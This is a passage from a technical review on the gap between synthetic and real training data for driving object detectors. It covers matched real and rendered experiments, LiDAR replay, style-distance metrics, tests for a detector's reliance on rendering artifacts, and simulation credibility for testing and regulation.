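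The choice of real training images has a similar effect on the gap for Sim 10k. In the KITTI test, detectors trained on Sim 10k scored 4 to 7 points below those trained on Cityscapes. Prabhu and colleagues report that, on Cityscapes test images, a detector trained on Sim 10k scored 41.8 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and one trained on Cityscapes scored 62.1, a gap of about 20 points. The two gaps are not strictly comparable because the thresholds and training procedures differ, but the second is probably larger mostly because the real training images came from the same source as the test images.

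Their results also limit how much of this gap can come from labelling. An existing adaptation method trained on Sim 10k plus unlabelled Cityscapes photographs scored 53.1, recovering 11 of the 20 points. Without Cityscapes labels, it could not have learned the annotators' habits. It could still have learned appearance, content or both, because unlabelled photographs show street layout as well as camera grain.

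### Rendered copies of photographs

An experiment has to compare real and rendered images of the same scenes to isolate the effect of rendering. *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* does this for industrial metal objects. It uses a dataset whose makers arranged the objects by hand, photographed them, recorded each object's pose, and captured the surrounding light in a 360-degree photograph. They then rendered every scene with the same poses and light.

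Three more rendered sets changed the poses, the lighting, or both. The new poses came from a physics engine that dropped the objects from 30 cm and let them settle. The new lighting came from 31 recordings of other indoor spaces.

The researchers trained Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also marks each object's pixels, from random weights on each set. They tested it on photographs of scenes that were not in the training set and averaged AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Training on the photographs produced the best detector, and training on their rendered copies produced the worst, which failed on real images. Of the rendered sets, the one with both varied poses and varied light did best. The set with real poses and varied light scored within 13 points of the photographs, while the set with varied poses and real light scored only 23.8.

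The exact copy had about 2,000 images, compared with about 29,000 when only the poses or only the light varied and 78,000 when both did. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 1,775 images from each set. The set with real poses and varied light now did slightly better than the fully randomized set, and the set with varied poses and real light fell to 5.2.

The photographs and the copies had the same objects in the same places, yet only the detector trained on photographs worked. The copies' appearance must therefore have caused most of the failure, which is the clearest evidence against the sceptic. The results also fit the argument for randomization, since varying the light improved the detector in both tests.

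When the backbone started with weights from COCO photographs and stayed frozen, all the detectors improved, and the exact copy became the best synthetic set despite being the smallest. The fully randomized set scored 71.5 with pretrained features, and the detector trained on photographs scored about 77, so the exact copy probably trailed the photographs by less than six points.

The same pairs of images produced a huge appearance gap with one training method and a small one with another, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of rendering in general. Nearly all the driving studies use pretrained backbones, so the low figure is more relevant to them. But the metal objects were an easy case in other ways, with exact 3D models, a narrow range of camera positions and no unfamiliar objects in the test.

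### Digital twins with deliberate faults

Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins*, built a similar pair of real and rendered image sets from household objects such as a mug, a drill and a box of crackers. They marked on the floor where a table and two lamps stood, photographed the objects with a phone, and recorded the light at the centre of the table. Artists then recreated the room and rendered 1,000 images of each object, matching the range of camera angles and distances in the photographs. The match is less exact than with the metal copies, because the renders reproduce the overall conditions rather than each photograph.

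The researchers trained Faster R-CNN, starting from COCO weights, ten times on each dataset. Training on the clean twin gave an average mAP of 81.9 on the photographs, while training on photographs gave 87.6. They attribute this 5.7-point gap to how accurately the boxes fit. This is plausible, because the detector trained on the twin scored 99.4 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, so it found almost every object and lost points mainly at stricter thresholds. The true gap may be even smaller if the real training and test photographs overlapped, which is unclear from the description of the experiment.

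The same detector's score fell much further on two other collections of real photographs, to 67.2 on single objects in varied surroundings and 37.8 on cluttered video frames in which objects hide one another. Since the training images were the same, the extra loss of up to 44 points comes from differences between the real test sets. Clutter and hidden objects are differences in content, but the cameras also differed.

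They then damaged the 3D models on purpose, one fault at a time, and trained new detectors. The faults imitate common errors in models built from photographs of an object. The table shows mAP for the clean twin and for the most severe version of each fault:

| Training images | Matching photographs | Varied surroundings | Cluttered video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 81.9 | 67.2 | 37.8 |
| Light at 10% strength | 81.1 | 66.4 | 38.2 |
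| Holes in the surface | 80.0 | 55.2 | 27.4 |
| Light from the wrong room | 72.9 | 62.7 | 33.6 |
| Blurred textures | 71.0 | 44.9 | 28.0 |
| Bumpy, distorted surface | 65.7 | 20.3 | 18.9 |

Dimming the light hardly mattered, perhaps because networks adjust for overall brightness. Distorted surfaces did the most harm in all three tests. They change the object's shape, so the fault is in the 3D model, and better light transport or camera simulation would not remove it.

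The faults affected some objects much more than others. Light from the wrong room lowered the average score by 9 points on the matching photographs, but more than half of that drop came from one object, a box of pudding, whose score fell from 83.8 to 4.8. With distorted surfaces, the pitcher's score fell from 90.4 to 4.7, and the detector most often mistook it for the coffee can. A detector that only looks for cars can't confuse one kind of object with another, so the losses in the table are a poor guide to how much the same faults would lower scores in driving.

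### A race replayed in simulation

The closest match between real and simulated driving comes from LiDAR, which records the positions of points in space instead of an image. Earlier comparisons used real and simulated drives through different places, so a difference in results could have come from a poor sensor model or from different traffic. Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, avoided this problem by replaying real drives. They recorded driverless race cars and their GPS positions on an oval track in Las Vegas in 2022, then reproduced every moment of the recording in a simulator with 3D models of the track and the cars.

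The resulting data consisted of 6,000 real scans and 6,000 simulated ones with the other car in the same place. The detector PointRCNN was trained five times on each set. On real scans, it scored 52.0 AP when trained on real scans and 38.2 when trained on simulated ones, using a 3D box overlap threshold of 0.7. The gap was almost 14 points even though the traffic was identical. A second detector of a different design led to the same conclusions.

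Huch and colleagues then tried to make the simulated sensor more realistic. A real LiDAR measures distances with small errors, so they added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 cm along each beam. This raised the score to 41.6 and closed about a quarter of the gap. Real sensors also lose some beams, especially from dark tyres and surfaces at a shallow angle, but removing 20% of the simulated points at random slightly lowered the score. Removing a larger share of distant points than near ones, as happens in reality, didn't help either.

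The gap also varied with distance. It was present for cars up to 33 metres away and beyond 67 metres, but practically absent in between. A general flaw in the simulated sensor would probably do some harm at every distance, so the average gap of 14 points may combine several effects.

Part of the gap could come from the labels rather than the simulated sensor. The researchers computed the real boxes from GPS positions that were not synchronised with the scans. They corrected most of the errors, but found one frame in which the box was still off by about 0.8 metres. A shift of that size along the length of a 4.88-metre car reduces the overlap of two otherwise identical boxes to 4.08/5.68 = 0.72, barely above the threshold. If the real boxes tended to be off in the same direction, a detector trained on them could learn the offset, while one trained on exact simulated boxes could not.

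The 14 points can't be applied to cameras, but the study shows that recreating traffic exactly is not enough to remove the gap. Its stated limitations include simple scenes with only one kind of object.

### A distance between image styles

Building matched pairs is laborious, so it would be useful to measure the appearance gap from the images alone. Yao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap*, propose a measure that is meant to ignore what a scene contains:

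1. The early layers of an image network pretrained on ImageNet turn each picture into a set of feature maps. Each map shows how strongly one kind of pattern appears at each position.
2. For every pair of maps, the program multiplies their values at each position and adds up the products. The results form a table called a Gram matrix.
3. A small network compresses the table into 64 numbers, called the style embedding.
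4. Training adjusts both networks so that all real images have similar embeddings and each synthetic dataset has distinct ones.
5. The score is the distance between the average embedding of a synthetic dataset and that of the real images.

The Gram matrix records which patterns occur together but not where they occur. If one map has the values 1 and 2 at two positions and another has 3 and 0 at the same positions, their entry is 1 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 3. Swapping the two positions in both maps gives 2 × 0 + 1 × 3, which is also 3.

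Yao and colleagues trained the system on KITTI, Cityscapes and both editions of Virtual KITTI, then applied it to other datasets as well. Lower scores mean a style closer to the real images:

| Images | Distance |
|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.103 |
| Cityscapes | 0.122 |
| CARLA, repainted to resemble Cityscapes | 0.135 |
| nuScenes (real) | 0.143 |
| CARLA, raw | 0.193 |
| SHIFT (made with CARLA) | 0.210 |
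| Virtual KITTI 2 | 0.275 |
| Virtual KITTI | 0.316 |

The measure correctly places the second edition of Virtual KITTI closer to real images than the first, without being given that ranking. It also detects the effect of repainting. However, it rates repainted CARLA frames as closer to reality than the photographs in nuScenes, so it seems to measure resemblance to KITTI and Cityscapes more than realism in general.

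The training method also makes the ranking of synthetic datasets hard to interpret. The system learned to place both editions of Virtual KITTI far from real images, but it never trained on CARLA or SHIFT. Those two may have lower distances because they look more realistic, or only because the system had not learned to recognise their particular flaws.

Yao and colleagues did not test whether the distances predict detection accuracy, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. The system learns whatever best separates rendered images from photographs, which may be a difference that does not harm a detector. The feature distances that Lepetit and colleagues measured between paired images were similarly weak evidence. Yao and colleagues' measure also treats all real datasets as one class, so it learns to ignore differences between cameras, even though these may account for some of the accuracy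 that detectors lose between BDD100K and KITTI. It also excludes content by design, so it cannot reflect how closely the scenes in two datasets match. Carlson and colleagues found that Virtual KITTI trained better detectors for KITTI than the more realistic GTA V did, probably because its streets match KITTI's.

The LiDAR study allows a small direct test of whether the distance between simulated and real data predicts detector accuracy. Huch and colleagues computed two common distances between the real scans and each of their three simulated versions. The earth mover's distance measures how far the points of one scan have to move to form the other. Ranking the versions by this distance gives the same order as ranking them by detector accuracy, but the distances were 17.31, 17.32 and 17.32, so the agreement could easily be luck. The Chamfer distance, which is based on how far each point is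 from its nearest neighbour in the other scan, was smallest for the version with 20% of its points removed, yet the detector trained on that version was the worst of the three. A developer who wants to know whether a change in rendering helps still has to train a detector and test it on real data.

### Why there is no single percentage

The paired experiments show that rendering contributes to the gap, although the sceptic is right about the size of content effects. With the scenes held fixed, rendered copies of metal objects were useless without pretrained features, and simulated LiDAR scans lowered performance by 14 points. The NeuralSRender comparison, which changed only the appearance of the CARLA scenes, also suggests that rendering matters. In the two camera experiments that began with features from photographs, the remaining loss was about six points or less, and some of that may be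 due to the bounding boxes. Switching to a different set of real photographs could cause a loss several times as large.

The two kinds of loss don't simply add up, so this doesn't show that rendering causes, say, a sixth of the gap. In the experiment by Sudhakar and colleagues, a detector trained on the clean twin scored 81.9 on matching photographs, and one trained on distorted models in varied surroundings scored 20.3, a total loss of 61.6 points. If the distortion is introduced first, it lowers the score by 16.3 points and the new surroundings lower it by another 45.3. If the new surroundings are introduced first, they lower the score by 14.8 points and the distortion lowers it by another 46.9. The distortion therefore accounts for either 26% or 76% of the loss, depending on the order.

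This is probably because a detector can cope with a poor model of an object when everything else is familiar, but has less to rely on in new surroundings. Matched pairs keep everything else familiar, so they may underestimate how much rendering artifacts matter on an unfamiliar road.

The pairs also don't separate several causes, because a rendered copy differs from its photograph in materials, light, camera effects, the accuracy of the 3D models and often the fit of the boxes. A low score shows that at least one of these differences did harm, but not whether the detector used an artifact to find the objects or learned features that work badly on photographs. The copies also contain the same objects as the test images, so these experiments miss the errors that unfamiliar car designs cause on real roads.

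Virtual KITTI allows a better test for camera images of traffic because it recreates five real drives. A researcher could train the same detector once on the real frames of those drives and once on the rendered copies, with boxes drawn by the same rule, and test both versions on other KITTI drives. Prakash and colleagues did train on the plain copies, but their real training set came from KITTI as a whole, so the difference in their scores reflects both the rendering and the many more streets in the real training set.

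## Testing for reliance on artifacts, and the value of tests in simulation

Training the same detector on matched real and rendered images shows which images work better, but not which cues it uses. To find that out, a developer has to change one artifact in the test images, keep everything else the same, and see whether the detections change.

### Why accuracy scores are not enough

A detector can improve on real images and still rely on an artifact. In the two-cue example, the detector trained only on rendered patches classified 50% of real patches correctly, no better than guessing. If half of its training patches are real, it labels as a car every real patch that has a car's shape, a hard outline, or both. It then detects 91% of the cars and mislabels 19% of the background, so its accuracy rises to 86%. But it still mislabels every background patch that has a hard outline. A developer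 who saw only the 36-point improvement could easily conclude that the detector no longer used the shortcut.

Held-out images from the same renderer are even less informative, because the artifact predicts the label in them too. Rendering more of them would only give a more precise estimate of the detector's accuracy when the artifact is present.

### Four tests

| Change to the test images | What to measure | Sign of reliance |
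|---|---|---|
| Remove the artifact from rendered images | Share of cars found | Falls more than after a control edit |
| Add the artifact to real images | Confidence in the same real cars | Rises more than after a control edit |
| Put the artifact on empty background | False alarms per edited patch | More than on patches with a control edit |
| Render the same scenes in a second engine | Share of cars found in each engine | Falls more than for a detector trained on photographs |

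Removing the artifact is convenient because the renderer can produce the image with and without it, and the bounding boxes stay the same. In the two-cue example, softening the outline of a correctly shaped rendered car lowers the detector's probability that it is a car from 99.9% to 8%.

Adding the artifact to photographs shows whether the detector also responds to it in real images. For an image-wide artifact such as missing noise, the developer would have to denoise the whole photograph. Denoising may make photographs easier for any detector, so the developer should run the same test on a detector trained on photographs for comparison.

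The most direct test of an object-tied artifact is to add it to empty background, where there is no car to find. In the example, adding a hard outline to a piece of background without a car's shape raises the predicted probability of a car from 0.1% to 92%. The test is of little use for image-wide artifacts.

Testing a detector on images from a second engine can show that it depends on the first engine's style, but not which part of that style matters, because edges, materials and light all change at once. The test also misses reliance on any artifact that the two engines share. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), the nearest precedent, describes tests of one pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators and recommends using more than one simulator. However, the tests were meant to find dangerous traffic situations, not to discover what the system had learned from its training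 images.

### A worked design

Suppose a developer has trained a detector on rendered cars placed in photographs and suspects that it relies on hard outlines. The test set is 1,000 new composites made the same way, each with one car.

The first edit softens the outline. Where a row of pixels crosses the edge of a dark car, the values 160, 160, 40, 40 become 160, 120, 80, 40, and two pixels change by 40 levels each. A car 100 pixels wide and 50 high has an outline of roughly 300 pixels, so the edit changes about 600 pixels.

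Any edit might make a car harder to detect, so the developer also needs a control edit of equal size. The control keeps the car's outline sharp and blurs edges inside it, such as those of the windows and doors, until it too has changed about 600 pixels by an average of 40 levels.

Softening the outline also makes the car's shape slightly less clear, which could hurt a detector with no shortcut. The developer therefore repeats the test with a detector trained on photographs. The confidence threshold should be fixed in advance, and an IoU threshold of 0.5 is sensible because a softer border may shift the boxes a little. The results might look like this:

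| Detector | Unedited | Outline softened | Control edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on composites | 90% | 54% | 87% |
| Trained on photographs | 85% | 82% | 83% |

The estimate of reliance is the extra loss from softening, minus the same loss for the comparison detector:

(87 − 54) − (83 − 82) = 32 percentage points

If the first detector had also dropped to 54% under the control edit, the developer could conclude only that the detector performs poorly on altered cars. If both detectors had dropped 33 points after softening, the likely cause would be the loss of shape.

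The 33-point loss is well beyond chance. Suppose the detector finds 340 cars only after the control edit and 10 only after softening. The standard error of the difference is then √(350 − 330²/1,000)/1,000, or about 1.6 points. This accounts only for variation in the choice of test images. Two training runs on the same data can produce different detectors, so the developer should repeat the test with detectors from several runs.

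Even a clear result would not show how much harm the shortcut does on the road. That depends on how many real cars lack a hard outline and how much real background has one, so the developer should then test the detector on photographs.

### Published tests

No published study appears to have run one of these tests on a driving detector trained on synthetic images. The closest example is a set of small side experiments in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). These experiments tested Grounding DINO, which looks for whatever a text prompt describes and was trained on large collections of captioned and labelled images, not rendered driving scenes.

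The researchers had used a generative model to paint unusual objects into street photographs, and Grounding DINO found them surprisingly easily. They wanted to know whether it was reacting to the objects or to traces of the editing. They made four kinds of edit where an object had been and gave the detector the prompt "object on the street":

| Edit | Detected |
|---|---|
| White oval | 175 of 179 |
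| Grey oval | 162 of 179 |
| Patch of road copied from elsewhere | 1 of 16 |
| Object replaced by generated empty road | 0 of 21 |

A visible edge is apparently not enough for the detector to report an object if the area inside looks like road. It ignored 15 of the 16 copied patches of road, which have visible edges. The empty generated areas suggest that the generative model's traces are not enough either. The results for the ovals would, on their own, suggest that the detector relies on edges, because the ovals have hard edges and a single colour, and it found grey ones exactly as often as it had found the real objects in the same photographs.

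The ovals are also a doubtful test of error, because a white oval on a road could reasonably count as an object. The other two tests are better designed but very small. One detection in 16 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%, and none in 21 with a rate of up to about 14%. Mütze and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary checks. A detector trained on composites might behave differently, because seams in its training images would have predicted the labels.

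*ReactBench-AD* (2026) checks for the opposite problem. It reports that driving models often fail to react to hazards inserted into their path, and tests whether they might be dismissing the objects as artifacts. An ordinary detector trained on photographs found 99.3% of the inserted objects, and some of the driving models also failed to brake for real stationary vehicles. But the check has no equivalent of the empty patches, so it can't rule out that artifacts made the objects easier for the detector to find.

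### False confidence and false alarms

Developers use simulation to test detectors as well as to train them, since they can't safely stage a child running into traffic thousands of times. If a detector responds to rendering artifacts, its scores in simulation can be wrong. A detector trained in the same simulator may score too high because the test images contain artifacts it has learned to use, while one trained on photographs may score too low because it has never seen those artifacts.

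*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the two outcomes false confidence and false alarms. False confidence is more dangerous, while false alarms lead engineers to fix faults in the simulator's images instead of in the car. The paper reviews 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap between simulated and real tests. Although 94% report some measurement or validation, only 61 combine different kinds of measure, such as sensor image quality and the car's behaviour. Even combining measures doesn't establish which differences change the outcome of a test.

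How realistic a simulator has to be depends on its purpose. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) pointed out that a simulator can be good enough for testing how a car plans its route through traffic but unsuitable for testing perception. Outlines and noise in the rendered images don't affect a planner that works from a list of object positions, but they can affect a camera detector, which has only the pixels to work from.

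### Testing on reconstructed drives

Neural reconstruction seems well suited to testing because it starts from real recordings. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, compared how detectors perform on real drives and on reconstructions of them. They used NeuRAD, a method for reconstructing driving scenes, on 111 daytime scenes from nuScenes, the driving dataset that includes nuImages. They held back some camera images from the reconstructions, rendered the same views, and gave both versions to three detectors trained on real images.

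These detectors estimate each object's position in 3D. FCOS3D works on one camera image at a time, while PETR and BEVFormer combine several cameras. The scores are mAP by the nuScenes rules, which match detections to objects by distance rather than IoU. "Fine-tuned" means that the researchers trained the detector further on real images mixed with reconstructed ones:

| Detector | Real images | Reconstructed images | Fine-tuned, real images | Fine-tuned, reconstructed images |
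|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 23.5 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 29.3 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 38.5 | 31.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the detectors scored 24% to 58% lower on reconstructed images than on real images of the same scenes. PETR and BEVFormer were practically equal on real images, but a developer comparing them on reconstructed images in simulation would have seen BEVFormer lead by almost nine points.

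Fine-tuning raised FCOS3D's score by 10 points on the same reconstructed test images. The images must have contained enough information to detect many of the objects it had missed before, so the artifacts, and not only missing information, had caused some of the misses.

Reconstructing many drives takes a lot of resources, so the researchers also trained a network to add similar artifacts to ordinary photographs. Fine-tuning on these images raised the scores on reconstructed images to 24.5 for FCOS3D, 26.1 for PETR and 33.0 for BEVFormer. Simple noise, blur, colour changes and resizing helped BEVFormer but barely helped FCOS3D and PETR.

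Lindström and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning narrows the gap with little or no loss on real images. This is fair for FCOS3D and BEVFormer, but PETR lost 3.5 points on real images with reconstructed training images and 7.2 with the imitations. Improving a detector's results in simulation is not worth making it worse on the road. The developer also has to use the fine-tuned version in the car, because otherwise the simulation would test a different detector.

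Fine-tuning could create a new shortcut. NeuRAD often renders moving objects less accurately than the static background, so its faults partly coincide with those objects. A detector trained on its images might learn that a smeared region is probably a vehicle, which would inflate its results in simulation. The researchers did not test this, but they did measure how closely each detector's output on a real view matched its output on the reconstructed version. Fine-tuning on reconstructed images raised this agreement from 46 to 59 out of 100 for FCOS3D and from 77 to 79 for BEVFormer. Agreement is a better guide than the average score because two sets of detections can have the same score but contain different mistakes. Even after fine-tuning, agreement was far from complete.

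All these figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers left out night scenes and heavy rain because current methods can't reproduce lens flare or spray. The test views also lay between recorded ones. When they moved the camera two metres to the side, about what a simulated lane change might need, BEVFormer's agreement fell from 77 to 60 and its mAP from 32.3 to 26.9, even after fine-tuning on imitated artifacts. No real photographs exist from the shifted positions, so it is unclear how much of this loss comes from rendering and how much from unusual viewpoints.

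They also found that two measures of visual similarity, FID and LPIPS, tracked BEVFormer's agreement fairly well from drive to drive. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for Yao and colleagues' style distance because it links the measures to detections. The relationship may not hold for other detectors, and it could arise because crowded or distant scenes lower both image quality and agreement.

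### Testing in a game engine

In 2024, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, asked the same question about game engines. The researchers, from the Dutch institute TNO, took YOLOv8 detectors trained on COCO photographs and tested them on five KITTI drives and their copies in Virtual KITTI 2. They also rebuilt an intersection in Eindhoven in the Unity engine, imitating its weather and light but placing the vehicles at random. The scores for the larger detector are average AP per frame, at a lenient IoU threshold of 0.25:

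| Scene | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, crowded city | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| KITTI, city road and busy intersection | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| KITTI, stationary at an intersection | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| KITTI, forest road | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| KITTI, motorway | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Eindhoven, daylight | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Eindhoven, daylight and rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Eindhoven, night | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Eindhoven, night and rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

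Simulated scores were too low in some scenes and slightly too high in others. On KITTI, the simulation correctly identified the easiest and hardest drives, which might be enough to decide where to look for problems.

The Eindhoven results are more troubling. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes that a simulated perception test is credible if it reproduces either the real performance or the way performance declines as conditions get worse. The simulation did not reproduce the decline. On real images, darkness alone lowered AP by only 0.03, and rain at night lowered it by another 0.15. In simulation, darkness alone lowered it by 0.17, and rain then raised it by 0.03. The real and simulated scores for rain at night are almost equal, but a developer relying on the simulation would have attributed the drop to darkness, when most of it on real images came with the rain.

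These differences may also have causes other than rendering. In the crowded KITTI scene, the software labelled 5,327 vehicles and the human annotators only 2,898, largely because the software also labels cars that are almost completely hidden. The detector missed 1,681 labelled vehicles in the simulated version and 345 in the real one, so some of that gap comes from the difference in labelling. The Eindhoven comparison uses only 60 real frames per condition, and the detector often missed simulated trucks or mistook them for cars. Restricting the comparison to cars made the real and simulated results more similar, though most differences remained statistically significant.

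Fokkinga and colleagues suggest using simulation to push detectors until they fail and to find difficult conditions, then collecting real images of those conditions. This is a sensible way to deal with false alarms, because testing on the real images would reveal them. It is less useful against false confidence, because a developer has no reason to collect real images of a condition that looks safe in simulation.

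### Requirements on simulation credibility

Regulators also require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its third annex sets out principles for assessing the credibility of a "virtual toolchain" used in validation, together with documentation requirements. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking but left Part 4 unchanged. WP.29 (2026), the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules, adopted a regulation on automated driving systems in June, and GRVA's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers frameworks for simulation credibility. Two industry standards have a wider scope. ISO 21448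 deals with hazards that arise without any component failing, such as a camera system misreading a scene, and ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. For a camera detector, a convincing case for credibility would probably have to include its detections on matched real and simulated scenes, because the Eindhoven images looked realistic to the researchers but were still misleading about driving at night.
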